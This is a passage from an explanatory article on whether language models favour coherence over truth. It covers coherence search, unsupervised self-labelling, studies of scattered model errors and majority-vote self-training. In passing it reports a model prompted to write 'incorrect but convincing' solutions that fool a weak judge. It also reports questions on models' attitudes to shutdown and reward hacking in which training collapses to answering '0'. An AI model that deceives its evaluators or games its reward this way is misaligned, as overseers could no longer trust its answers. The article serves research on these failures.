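| Another sauce on fries | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |

Mayo is not the best answer to either question taken separately. Mustard on burgers has a probability of 35 per cent, against 30 per cent for mayo, and ketchup beats mayo on fries by the same margin. But mayo on both has a joint probability of 30 per cent, against 17.5 per cent for mustard on burgers with ketchup on fries. Mayo on both is also the more coherent pair, with a coherence of −1.74 against −2.51.

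Choosing mayo twice gives the best chance of getting both answers right, but choosing mustard and ketchup gets more answers right on average (0.7 out of two, compared with 0.6). Accuracy tests usually score each answer separately, so the most coherent set of answers is not always the most accurate, even if the model's probabilities are perfect.

Philosophers would also question whether joint probability measures coherence. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares two pairs of witnesses. In the first pair, both witnesses accuse John. In the second, one says it was John or James, and the other says it was John or Mary. Within each pair, both witnesses are right only if John did it, so the pairs have equal joint probabilities, but the first pair clearly agrees better. Tomoji Shogenji proposed dividing the joint probability by the product of the separate probabilities, which removes the effect of how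 plausible each statement is by itself. On his measure, the mayo pair scores 3.3, and mustard with ketchup scores 1.4.

### Searching for the most coherent answers

A hundred questions with two possible answers each allow more than 10³⁰ sets of answers, far too many to check. Qiu and colleagues use a standard technique called Gibbs sampling:

1. Start with some answer to every question.
2. Pick a question at random and delete its answer.
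3. Put all the other questions and answers in the model's prompt, and draw a new answer to the chosen question.
4. Repeat many times.

In the long run, this process visits more coherent sets more often. A setting called β controls how strongly it favours them.

The guarantee holds only if the process can get from any set of answers to any other. The zeros in the sauce table prevent this. A search that starts with ketchup on the fries and mustard on the burgers will never find the mayo pair, because the ketchup rules out mayo on the burgers and the mustard rules out mayo on the fries. If each of the four impossible pairings had a 1 per cent chance instead, with the other non-mayo pairings reduced to match, a new draw for the burgers would be mayo about 3 per cent of the time. The next draw for the fries would then be mayo 94 per cent of the time. A real search can also spend a long time on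 a worse set before it finds a better one.

Several existing methods resemble this search. One is debate, in which copies of a model argue for and against a claim, each revising its argument in response to the other. Qiu and colleagues treat debate as Gibbs sampling with two questions, why the claim is right and why it is wrong. This treatment works if the debaters take turns. In their written procedure, however, each debater replies to the other's previous argument at the same time, which can keep the two arguments mismatched. Similarly, if someone has mayo on burgers and ketchup on fries and redraws both sauces at once, each to match the other, the sauces swap and still don't match. The result also concerns only the arguments, so a judge still has to decide whether the claim is true.

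In simple bootstrapping, a model answers questions in sequence with its earlier answers in the prompt, and never revises them. This matches Gibbs sampling when β is 1 and becomes a worse approximation as the search favours coherence more strongly. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduces internal coherence maximisation (ICM), which scores a set of answers by its mutual predictability, the sum of the log probabilities of each answer given all the others. Qiu and colleagues' score conditions each answer only on the earlier ones. The two scores should favour similar sets when there are many questions and each answer depends only weakly on any other.

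### What the theorem guarantees

The mathematical case begins with a result about luck. Suppose a researcher knows the correct answers to N questions, picked at random from a larger collection, and uses them to test a set of answers to the whole collection. The set might do well on those N questions by chance. Qiu and colleagues show that, with probability 1 − δ, its accuracy on the N questions differs from its accuracy on the whole collection by no more than

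√((2L + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N)

where L is the length of the set's description in bits. With 10,000 known answers and δ at 1 per cent, the margin is about 10 percentage points for a set that takes 100 bits to describe, and about 32 points for one that takes 1,000. Good results on the known questions are therefore better evidence for a coherent set than for an incoherent one.

This suggests choosing the set with the highest accuracy on the known questions after subtracting a penalty based on this margin. The description length depends on which model supplies the probabilities. Theorem 5.5 in the paper gives a lower bound on the chosen set's accuracy. The bound is highest when the model's probabilities are as close as possible to those of the process that generates correct answers. Closeness is measured by the average number of extra bits needed to describe correct answers using the model's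 probabilities instead of the true ones. Qiu and colleagues conclude that a pretrained model is the best practical choice because it has learned from the largest available sample.

They acknowledge that this proves little. The theorem covers only the worst outcomes, with δ extremely small, and a method with the best worst case can easily perform worse than others in ordinary use. They have not compared coherence with other penalties in an experiment.

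The theorem also assumes that some correct answers are available when choosing the set, but the methods it is supposed to explain use none. Qiu and colleagues conjecture, with an informal argument, that pretraining has already supplied the equivalent of those answers. This conjecture requires that a model trained to predict what people write has probabilities close to those of correct answers, which is an assumption about the text that no theorem about coherence can establish.

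### Experiments with a weak judge and school mathematics

In one experiment, Qiu and colleagues tested whether coherence could help a weak model judge the work of a much stronger one. They had GPT-5 solve groups of about five related problems in applied mathematics, sometimes honestly and sometimes with instructions to write solutions that were "incorrect but convincing". A model with 0.6 billion parameters then scored the solutions. The deceptive solutions scored higher when the model rated each one separately by the probability it assigned to the text, but the honest ones scored higher when the researchers measured how much the solutions raised one another's probability, which is the logarithm of Shogenji's measure.

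This result is striking because the judge was far too weak to follow the mathematics. But the comparison was with a weak baseline, since the probability of a text is a poor test of whether it is correct. Qiu and colleagues also go too far when they say that making answers plausible across many related questions is equivalent to being truthful. Krestnikov's small models could not tell the truth from errors that all followed a single false rule. A harder test would be to give the judge false solutions that are all based on the same mistake.

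Another experiment used coherence to improve a model's answers. The researchers gave 100 problems from GSM8K, a collection of school-level mathematics questions, to a version of Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters. In each round, they kept a random quarter of its answers as examples in the prompt and had it answer the other questions again. Over 100 runs, average accuracy rose from 24.86 per cent to 35.58 per cent after 40 rounds, although the researchers never told the model which answers were correct.

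The average of each run's best round was higher, at 45.90 per cent, but finding the best round requires the answer key. In a second set of runs, accuracy on 200 questions that the search never used rose from 30.5 to 38.1 per cent. The best single round across all runs reached 39.3 per cent, while choosing the best round separately for each run gave 46.6. More than seven points of that higher figure therefore came from selecting each run's best round after the answers had been scored.

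Some of the real improvement may reflect ability the model already had. Its developer, Meta, reports a score of 44.4 per cent on GSM8K with different prompts, so the starting prompts probably didn't bring out all the model could do.

### When the search goes too far

In early versions of the GSM8K experiment, some runs collapsed into a narrow range of answers that were coherent but more often wrong. Qiu and colleagues reduced the problem by drawing about half of the new answers using the original prompt instead of the model's latest answers, which kept the search closer to where it began.

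They saw a similar drift in style when they ran 2,048 rounds of Gibbs sampling with Claude 3.5 Haiku on 12 scientific questions and 4 emotional ones. The scientific answers gradually took on the tone of the emotional ones, until an explanation of photosynthesis included the phrase "biochemical becoming". They chose this example because the effect was clearest there. It shows that a search for coherence can make answers alike in ways unrelated to truth, but because it concerns style, it does not show that the answers became less accurate.

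Qiu and colleagues call this general problem overoptimisation. They suggest stopping earlier, using fewer questions, or favouring coherence less strongly, and adjusting these until accuracy is highest. But nobody can do that directly without an answer key, and coherence would be most useful when there isn't one.

The type of scoring model matters too. They compared pretrained models, chat models and models trained to reason, using each to score the coherence of text written by eight other systems. As the scoring models got larger, the pretrained models' scores came to track the quality of the eight systems most closely, and the chat models' scores least closely. This fits the theorem, but they measured quality by a public ranking based on which answers people prefer, and people sometimes prefer false answers.

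### Training a model on its own labels

The best practical evidence comes from ICM. Wen and colleagues gave a pretrained model thousands of claims, such as a proposed solution to a mathematics problem, and had it label each one true or false without giving it any correct labels. The process starts with about eight random labels. It then repeatedly picks a claim, gives it whichever label the model finds more probable given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions this creates. It keeps the change if the overall score improves, and occasionally keeps one that lowers the score to avoid getting stuck too early.

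The score is mutual predictability, multiplied by a constant, minus the number of contradictions. Subtracting contradictions prevents a high score from simply giving every claim the same label. Suppose one pair of claims is that lying is more harmless than honesty and the reverse, and another is that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code and the reverse. It is consistent to label honesty and correct code as more harmless, but also to label lying and cheating as more harmless. Mutual predictability favours the first labelling because it fits what the model has learned about harmlessness.

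Wen and colleagues then trained models on the labels ICM produced and compared them with models trained on external labels. The table shows their accuracy on new examples.

| Task | ICM labels | Supplied labels | Source of supplied labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking mathematics solutions | 77.0% | 78.1% | Correct answers |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% | Correct answers |
| Guessing an author's gender | 79.7% | 80.5% | Correct answers |
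| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0% | 65.5% | One human judgement each |

On the first three tasks, ICM came within about a point of training on correct labels. An earlier method that relied on consistency alone scored only 63 per cent on the misconceptions, which suggests that what coherence requires beyond consistency made a large difference. Models also learned more from ICM's labels than from correct labels that the researchers had randomly corrupted to the same accuracy.

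On the last task, ICM predicted the majority view of four people better than single human judgements did. This is some evidence against Queloz's doubts about normative questions, but only for ordinary judgements on which most people agree. It does not show that coherence can settle a real conflict between values.

Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it scored about as well as an assistant trained with Anthropic's human labels. It did better on conversation and safety but worse on mathematics and coding. Another AI model gave the scores, so this is weaker evidence of accuracy than the tests with known answers.

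ICM did no better than chance on a task its developers designed to defeat it. They imagined someone who likes poems about the sun, and asked a model to label which of two poems was better, where the right answer was always the one that mentioned the sun. Preferring sun poems is a coherent rule, but nothing in the model's training would lead it to that rule when asked about quality. ICM can find only concepts that are already salient to the model, meaning ones it represents strongly. Later researchers have tested similar methods on harder data, where the salient feature is something other than truth.

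### Coherent but false

Qiu and colleagues respond to the objection that a search for coherence might settle on a conspiracy theory. They argue that pretraining has exposed the model to an enormous amount of evidence, so a false system that conflicts with this evidence will already have low coherence. They add that mistaken ideologies have almost always lost coherence when faced with new observations, and give the example of defences of slavery after the idea of universal human rights was introduced. But that idea is a moral principle rather than an observation, and the search itself adds no new observations.

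The reply about pretraining is stronger, but Qiu and colleagues say it holds only if the correct set of answers is more coherent, according to the model, than an average set drawn from the model's own probabilities. Otherwise, they say, the search may settle on answers that are coherent but false.

Meeting the condition does not guarantee that a search without known answers to guide it will find the correct set, because that set must be more coherent than every other set, not just the average. Suppose a model gives 25 per cent to the correct set, 30 per cent to a set based on a popular myth, and 1 per cent to each of 45 muddled sets. The correct set has a coherence of −2, better than the average of about −4, but a search for the most coherent set will still select the one based on the myth.

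Coherence may fail to lead towards truth when the training texts share an error. Writers copy from one another, and a mistake that many repeat will make other mistakes of the same kind more predictable, just as Smith's photograph made his accusers agree. ICM's 91 per cent on common misconceptions shows that the method can work even when a false belief is popular. But people have written a great deal to correct well-known misconceptions, and models learn from those corrections too, so an error that hardly anyone has noticed would be much harder to catch.

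Coherence also helps little with questions that the training text hardly covers. If the questions are unrelated to what the model has learned, the lower bound in Theorem 5.5 can fall so low that it guarantees nothing. Qiu and colleagues warn that a search over many questions in a narrow field can outweigh the few relevant training examples, with no limit on the damage to accuracy. Wen and colleagues found a similar but milder problem when they compared ways of training models to score other models' answers. On two difficult sets of questions, most of these models scored close to chance, including those trained with ICM, while one trained on 5,000 human comparisons reached 66 per cent.

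## The case that incoherence is the larger problem

A model can only protect a coherent set of beliefs from evidence if it has one, and some researchers doubt that models do. Current models often give different answers when someone asks the same question twice, and they sometimes assign probabilities that cannot all be right. If this inconsistency is the bigger problem, developers should worry more about models that hardly hold a position than about models that hold one too firmly.

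Recent evidence comes from tests of agents, which are language models that carry out tasks using software tools. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model made five attempts at each of 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer service tasks. A model's consistency score on a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of its attempts that succeed. Succeeding every time scores 1, four times in five scores 0.36, and three times in five scores 0.04.

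Consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Many models also did worse when the researchers merely reworded the instructions. But an agent that fails every time also scores 1 for consistency, so a high score shows only that an agent's results are repeatable.

### Bias and variance in a model's mistakes

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how much of a model's error is unrepeatable. They did most of the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, and wanted to know whether advanced AI systems will fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" that pursues no goal consistently. Their method uses a standard result from statistics:

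average squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is the model's consistent error, measured as the gap between its average answer and the correct one. Variance measures how widely its answers scatter around their average. Error incoherence is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model makes exactly the same mistake on every attempt, and 1 if its answers vary but their average is correct.

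Suppose two models judge a true claim. One gives it a probability of 0.3 on every attempt. Its squared error is 0.49, all from bias, so its error incoherence is 0. The other gives 0.9 on half its attempts and 0.1 on the rest, so its average squared error is 0.41. Its average answer is 0.5, so bias² is 0.25 and variance is 0.16. Its error incoherence is 0.16/0.41, or 39 per cent.

Incoherence here means variation across a model's attempts, not conflict among its beliefs. A model would score 0 if it contradicted itself in exactly the same way every time, and could score highly if it gave a different answer each time, even if each argument looked flawless.

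The main tests covered Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, all current in the summer of 2025. The tasks included answering multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, fixing real software, and answering questions about the model's own attitudes, such as its attitude to being shut down. The researchers generally collected 30 attempts at each. In one extreme case, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers to a question about being disconnected on almost every attempt.

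The clearest finding was that errors became more scattered as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues controlled for difficulty by comparing longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Accuracy was similar, but the errors in the longer attempts were much more scattered. By contrast, raising a model's reasoning budget, a setting that allows it to write more before answering, improved accuracy and slightly reduced error incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4.

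Larger models were more accurate, but their remaining mistakes were not always more repeatable. Larger Qwen3 models made errors that were less scattered on easy questions but more scattered on the hardest ones, where extra size reduced bias faster than variance. Extra size also reduced bias faster than variance when the researchers trained small models from scratch to imitate an algorithm that searches step by step for the lowest point of a mathematical function.

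### Objections to the study

*The Hot Mess of AI* suggests that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a goal nobody intended. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the paper's measure of incoherence has little to do with the ordinary meaning of the word. A model that was almost always right would count as highly incoherent if its few mistakes were scattered, and a broken model that always gave the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. The post also says that larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones in most of the experiments.

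The research team replied that the name had caused confusion and proposed the more precise "cross-sample error-consistency". The revised paper uses "error-incoherence" where the original abstract had "incoherence". Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, the senior researcher, apologised for a hastily written blog summary but defended the paper. He agreed that the effect of model size is complex, but called the link between incoherence and task length "extremely robust". He also argued that a nearly perfect model is safer if its errors are scattered than if they all point the same way, because its bad behaviour is then less likely to recur. This is a reasonable defence of using the measure to classify failures, but the measure still doesn't show how well a model's beliefs fit together.

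*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the finding about length. For any reasoner, a long argument can make more of the available answers look plausible than a short one. The extra scatter in longer attempts might therefore come from the questions rather than from anything particular to the models. The correlation would still be real, but its cause would be unclear. Hägele and colleagues say they did not investigate the mechanism.

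One possible cause is that models lose track of information from early in a long task. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* predicts that this accounts for most of the scatter, and proposes testing it by repeating the information just before the model decides. The post reports no results, but the test could also help show whether models dismiss evidence. In the murder case, repeating the alibi should help a model that had lost track of it, but not one that had explained it away.

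The research team's reply also mentioned a kind of coherence that the study did not measure, which is whether the errors within a single attempt fit with one another. This kind matters more for the worry about dismissing evidence. A model might investigate the murder several times, and on one attempt guess early that Dunnit is guilty and explain away whatever conflicts with that guess. On another it might start by suspecting someone else and defend that theory in the same way. The verdicts would be scattered even though each attempt favoured coherence over truth. Favouring coherence might cause some of the scatter, by turning small differences in an early guess into opposite conclusions. Nobody has shown that this explains the study's results, but the possibility means that high error incoherence is not evidence that models weigh evidence fairly.

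### What consistency guarantees

Models can also be incoherent by contradicting themselves. For example, a model might give a claim a probability of 0.7 and its denial a probability of 0.5, when the two should add up to 1. *Dominating countably many forecasts* (2014) describes two ways the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti showed what is wrong with such forecasts.

One argument uses bets. Suppose an AI system gives a claim a 70% probability of being true and a 50% probability of being false. Someone who trusted both probabilities would think it fair to pay 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the claim is true, and 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it is false. If they bought both, they would spend $1.20 and get back $1 whether or not the claim was true.

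The other uses the squared errors behind the Brier score. This table adds the error on the claim to the error on its denial.

| Probabilities of the claim and its denial | Total error if the claim is true | Total error if the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.0002 | 1.96 |

Probabilities of 0.6 for a claim and 0.4 for its denial are consistent, and they are more accurate than the inconsistent pair 0.7 and 0.5 whether or not the claim is true. On a graph with the claim's probability on the horizontal axis and the denial's on the vertical, the consistent pairs form a straight line from (1, 0), the perfect forecast if the claim is true, to (0, 1), the perfect forecast if it is false. The nearest point on this line to (0.7, 0.5) is (0.6, 0.4). Moving there brings the forecast closer to both ends, and by Pythagoras's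 theorem it reduces the squared error by 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 in either case.

De Finetti proved a general version of this result for squared error. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, extended it to every continuous scoring rule that, like the Brier score, rewards honest forecasts. If a set of forecasts breaks the rules of probability, some consistent set scores better in every possible case, while no consistent set can be beaten in this way. De Finetti called consistent forecasts "coherent", but his condition requires only consistency.

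The theorem gives no reason to prefer one consistent set to another. The pair 0.99 and 0.01 is as consistent as 0.6 and 0.4, but if the claim is false, its error is 1.96, compared with 0.74 for the inconsistent pair. Fixing the inconsistency guarantees a reduction in error of only 0.02, whereas becoming confident in the wrong answer can increase it by more than sixty times that amount.

A set of inconsistent answers must contain a mistake, though a consistent set may contain one too. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) uses inconsistency to find errors in answers that nobody can check directly. If a model gives Argentina a 50 per cent chance of winning the World Cup but a lower chance of getting through the group stage, at least one forecast must be wrong, though the contradiction doesn't show which.

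They also tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than any human. In positions without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board does not change who is winning. But in 0.6 per cent of 200,000 such positions, doing so shifted Leela's evaluation by more than 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1. An excellent reasoner can still be inconsistent, so contradictions in a model do not show that its reasoning is poor overall.

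Consistency can still be a useful sign of accuracy. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) found that the more consistent models they tested tended to make better forecasts, with a correlation above 0.9 on some checks. They then built a forecaster that adjusted a model's probabilities to remove contradictions between related questions. Its answers became more consistent on the checks it adjusted for but not on others, and its forecasts were no more accurate. A likely explanation is that knowing more makes a model both more accurate and more consistent, while removing contradictions adds no knowledge.

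### What averaging leaves behind

If scatter is the main problem, an obvious remedy is to combine many attempts. Hägele and colleagues tried this with 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question, averaging the probabilities in groups of up to 32. Variance fell roughly in inverse proportion to group size, but bias did not change.

Averaging a model's answers helps only with the mistakes that differ from one attempt to the next. In the earlier example, averaging enough answers from the model that alternates between 0.9 and 0.1 would bring its probability to 0.5 and reduce its squared error from 0.41 to 0.25. The model that always gives 0.3 would still have a squared error of 0.49.

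Taking a majority vote can make repeated mistakes more common. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions. On 80 of them, each attempt has a 70 per cent chance of being right. On the other 20, a false assumption lowers the chance to 20 per cent. The table compares single attempts with the majority answer from 25 independent attempts.

| | Single attempt | Majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 80 ordinary questions | 70% | 98% |
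| Correct on the 20 misleading questions | 20% | 0.04% |
| Correct overall | 60% | 79% |
| Same answer when the process is repeated | 60% | 97% |

Voting makes this model much more accurate, so people who see incoherence as the larger problem are right that reducing scatter in its answers is worthwhile. But voting improves repeatability much more than accuracy. Someone who judged the system by how often it repeated its answers would trust it too much, and asking again would no longer expose its mistakes on the misleading questions. If a developer trained the model on its own majority votes, the model could learn those mistakes.

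Averaging a model's answers doesn't remove mistakes it makes repeatedly, and a habit of explaining away the same kind of evidence would be one of them. Too much coherence therefore remains a concern even if current models are mostly too inconsistent.

Using different models can remove some of the mistakes that a single model repeats. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), several models from different families each solve a problem independently, and the most common answer wins. This works when their wrong answers differ, but not when they share an error. In the study, shared errors limited how far voting could reduce the error rate in science, but hardly did so in mathematics.

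Models used to judge other systems' answers also share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten such judges, which together provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. A standard formula gives the same figure:

10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

By the same formula, no number of judges with that level of correlation would provide as much information as five independent ones. The correlation was even stronger among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies.

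## What happens when a model is rewarded for agreeing with itself

Taking a vote among a model's answers doesn't change the model, but developers can also train the model on the result by rewarding it for giving its most common answer. The training goal is then coherence, because the reward depends only on whether an answer matches the model's other answers.

### When a measure becomes a target

Developers want correct answers but have no answer key, so this majority-vote reward uses agreement as a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for correctness. The two often go together, but a measure tends to become a worse guide once people make it a target. This is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who stated a version of it in 1975.

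Some proxies remain reliable under this pressure. Suppose a marker makes random mistakes, rewarding 80 per cent of correct answers and 20 per cent of wrong ones. A model still gets the most reward by answering correctly, so the mistakes slow its learning but don't change what it should learn. A marker who rewards length is more dangerous. If careful solutions tend to be longer, length predicts correctness at first. But a model can get the top reward by padding wrong answers, and stronger training makes that more likely.

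Rewarding agreement can fail in the same way. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model could exploit majority-vote reward by answering "0" to every mathematics question. Its answers would always agree, so it would get the same reward as a model that answered every question correctly.

### Sampling, voting and rewarding

Majority-vote training repeats five steps:

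1. Take a batch of questions without known answers.
2. Have the model attempt each question several times.
3. Treat the commonest answer to each question as if it were correct.
4. Give a reward of 1 to every attempt that matches it and 0 to the rest.
5. Adjust the model's parameters so that attempts with above-average rewards become more probable and the others less so.

If 7 of 11 attempts at a question end in "12", the average reward is 7/11, or 0.64. The reward for each "12" is then 0.36 above average, and the reward for each other answer is 0.64 below. If all 11 attempts agree, every reward equals the average, so the question has no effect on the update.

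Suppose a question has two possible answers. A model that is right 60 per cent of the time will produce a correct majority in about 75 per cent of 11-sample votes, but a model that is right 40 per cent of the time will do so in only about 25 per cent. Voting amplifies whichever answer the model already gives more often, and training on the vote makes the model give that answer more often still.

Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Co-RL*, derived the average course of this training for a single question. Let p be the probability of a correct answer, and C the number of correct answers among K attempts. Then p changes at the rate

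η × p(1 − p) × the average of ±√(C(K − C))/K

where η sets the speed of learning. The sign is plus when correct answers are in the majority and minus when they are in the minority. At 50 per cent the pluses and minuses cancel, but the balance is unstable. A model that starts above 50 per cent moves towards 100, and one that starts below moves towards zero. With 11 attempts and an illustrative step size of 1, two updates take a model from 60 per cent to 65 and then 72, or from 40 per cent to 35 and then 28.

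Zhang, Yao and colleagues prove a similar result without limiting the number of possible answers. In what they call model collapse, training drives the probability of the model's most common answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is true. With many possible answers, the most common one can be correct even if the model is usually wrong. For example, training will push a model towards the truth if it is right 30 per cent of the time and gives no single wrong answer more than 10 per cent of the time. Yang and colleagues treat all wrong answers as one, so their 50 per cent threshold is too high for questions like this.

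If training on one question didn't affect the others, the damage would be limited. In the earlier example of 100 yes-or-no questions, accuracy would rise to 100 per cent on the 80 that the model usually gets right and fall to zero on the 20 that it usually gets wrong, so overall accuracy would rise from 60 to 80 per cent and stay there. The model would be certain of 20 wrong answers, but it would answer the other 80 questions more reliably than before.

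### Collapses in practice

In *Co-rewarding*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report a worse outcome, with majority-vote training collapsing on two sets of mathematics questions, MATH (7,500 questions) and DAPO-14k (about 14,100). They trained Qwen and Llama models with up to 8 billion parameters, small by current standards, on these and other sets, and tracked accuracy during training on 5,000 separate questions. For MATH and DAPO-14k, they plotted runs of two models on each set.

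The reward quickly reached its maximum as the models' responses became short. The share of majority answers that matched the answer key rose briefly and then fell almost to zero.

The harm from majority-vote training depended on the training questions. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 90 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, after majority-vote training on MATH. It scored 64 per cent after majority-vote training on DAPO-14k, compared with 85 per cent after training on that dataset's correct answers.

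In one example, a model trained by majority vote had to find the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator. It correctly calculated the fraction as 109/33 and the sum as 142, but then gave 0 as its final answer. The reward used in training had depended only on final answers.

Yang and colleagues also saw majority-vote training fail late in their runs. Accuracy collapsed on Qwen2.5-7B and declined steadily on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In one run, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that handles images as well as text, averaged 51.9 per cent on four tests before training and 48.0 per cent after.

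The one-question calculation can't explain a fall to nearly zero, because the model should have kept answering correctly on questions where the majority was already correct. Training on some questions must have changed the answers to others. An answer of "0" can spread this way because a model can give it to any question. Once it becomes the majority answer on some questions, the reward may make it more probable on others, where it then becomes the majority answer too.

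### Why wrong votes can cancel

Training on one question can also improve a model's answers to others. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, start from an earlier experiment with a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. Before training, the majority answer from 64 attempts was correct on 66.4 per cent of the questions. After majority-vote training on those questions, the model's single attempts averaged above 66.4 per cent, and its majority answer was correct on 85.2 per cent. If training only strengthened the model's original majority answer to each question, single attempts could not have averaged above 66.4 per cent.

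Their explanation is that all questions share the same parameters. The training algorithm adds up the changes computed from each question in a batch and applies the total. In batches of 64 or 128 questions, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1 per cent of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong vote therefore has little effect on its own question, and the result depends on the combined effect of all the votes.

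Wilson and colleagues compare the total update with the one that correct answers would have produced, and divide the gap between them into two parts. Shrinkage is the part of the correct update that the votes don't produce, so the model takes a smaller step in the right direction. Misdirection is movement at right angles to the correct update.

The effects of wrong votes can mostly cancel out when their errors are unrelated. Suppose, for example, that a batch of 256 questions moves a model 256 units in the right direction, while 64 wrong votes each push it 10 units sideways. If the sideways pushes point in unrelated directions, their total grows only with the square root of their number, to about 10 × √64 = 80 units. If they all point the same way, the total is 640. In a batch four times as large, the correct movement is 1,024 units, and the sideways movement is about 160 units if the errors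 are unrelated or 2,560 if they are shared. Quadrupling the batch therefore halves the relative effect of unrelated errors but does not change that of shared ones.

In a very large batch, misdirection as a fraction of the correct update approaches

ε × (sₑ/s_g) × √(ρₑ/ρ_g)

Here ε is the share of questions with wrong votes, and sₑ and s_g are the sizes of a typical error and a typical correct contribution. ρₑ measures how closely the errors line up with each other across questions, and ρ_g measures the same for the correct contributions. If ρₑ is zero, misdirection disappears no matter how many votes are wrong.

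When the majority answer to a question is wrong, the model must have made the same mistake repeatedly on that question. The previous section's distinction between bias and variance concerned this kind of repetition. The effect of training, however, depends on whether mistakes on different questions push the model in the same direction.

### What the measurements found

Wilson and colleagues measured the updates on five Qwen and Llama models with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. They compared the updates' directions using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if two updates point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Even two updates based on correct answers agreed partly when they came from different questions, with cosines between 0.37 and 0.84. Majority-vote updates agreed with correct-answer updates about as well, with cosines between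 0.36 and 0.83. After the researchers corrected for chance differences between sets of questions, the cosine between majority-vote and correct-answer updates was within one or two hundredths of 1 for every model.

These comparisons leave out questions that the model got right on every attempt or wrong on every attempt, because an answer key produces no update from them. Majority voting can still produce an update when the attempts are all wrong but give different answers. For Qwen3-4B-Base, including the omitted questions left the corrected cosine close to 1, at 0.985, but raised misdirection within the batch from 43 to 75 per cent of the size of the correct update.

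The most informative test used Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The researchers reversed some of the rewards for correctness, either at random or by a shared rule that marked the longest correct responses wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right. The table gives the corrected cosine with the true update. Values slightly above 1 come from sampling error.

| Share of rewards reversed | Reversed at random | Reversed by the length rule |
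|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Reversing rewards at random shrinks the expected update but doesn't change its direction. If a fraction ε of the rewards is wrong, the update keeps 1 − 2ε of its size, or 40 per cent when ε is 30 per cent. Reversing a tenth of the rewards by a shared rule misdirected training more than reversing nearly a third at random. When the model's own majority votes set the rewards, 7.5 per cent of the rewards were wrong, but the update had a cosine of 0.997 with the one from correct rewards, so the errors behaved like random ones.

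Training on these votes corrected some mistakes. Of 134 difficult problems that Qwen3-4B-Base never saw in training, its majority answer was initially wrong on 66. After 20 training steps, the majority answer had become correct on 13 of those 66 and incorrect on only 3 of the other 68. Drawing new samples without training would have corrected about 5 of the 66.

Training on correct answers still produced a better model than majority-vote training. On MATH-500, a test of 500 problems, it raised the accuracy of single attempts by 26.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for majority-vote training. The difference was larger when the answer was chosen by majority vote over 64 attempts. Accuracy then rose from 74.7 per cent to 84.5 with correct answers, but only to 77.2 with majority-vote training. Majority-vote training mostly made the model more likely to give, on a single attempt, the answer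 it would have reached by voting. Doubling the batch size did not close the gap between the two methods.

The training runs were also short, at 26 steps on one model, whereas some in *Co-rewarding* lasted about 300. Wilson and colleagues found that the errors from successive steps were slightly aligned, so they built up a little faster than chance would predict. A small shared error might therefore do no visible harm in 20 steps and still lead to a collapse later. Nobody has tracked the alignment of errors through a collapse, so this way of reconciling the two sets of results is a conjecture.

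The findings turn the disagreement about coherence into a question researchers can test, which is whether a model's mistakes follow a common pattern. In mathematics, many mistakes are slips particular to one problem, so rewarding agreement can be a fair substitute for rewarding truth, at least for a while. Wilson and colleagues expect it to fail where a misconception is widespread. A mistaken theory of a disease, for example, could produce matching errors on hundreds of medical questions. The model's error rate would not reveal this danger, because a few errors with a common cause can do more harm than many unrelated ones.

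### Bringing in a second view

Several remedies base the reward on something other than the model's current answers to the same question. In Co-RL, two models train together, each rewarded for matching the other's majority answer. Yang and colleagues show that, when a question has two possible answers and the models learn at the same speed, both end up right if their starting probabilities of being right add up to more than 1, and both end up wrong if the sum is less than 1.

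They give the example of two models, one of which is right 90 per cent of the time on half the questions and 20 per cent on the rest, while the other is the reverse. Trained on its own votes, each would finish with half the questions right. Trained on each other's votes, both would get all of them right, because their accuracies on each half add up to more than 100 per cent. But training on each other's votes can also do harm when the sum is below 100 per cent. If the models start at 60 and 30 per cent, the first would reach the right answer alone, but together both would settle on the wrong one.

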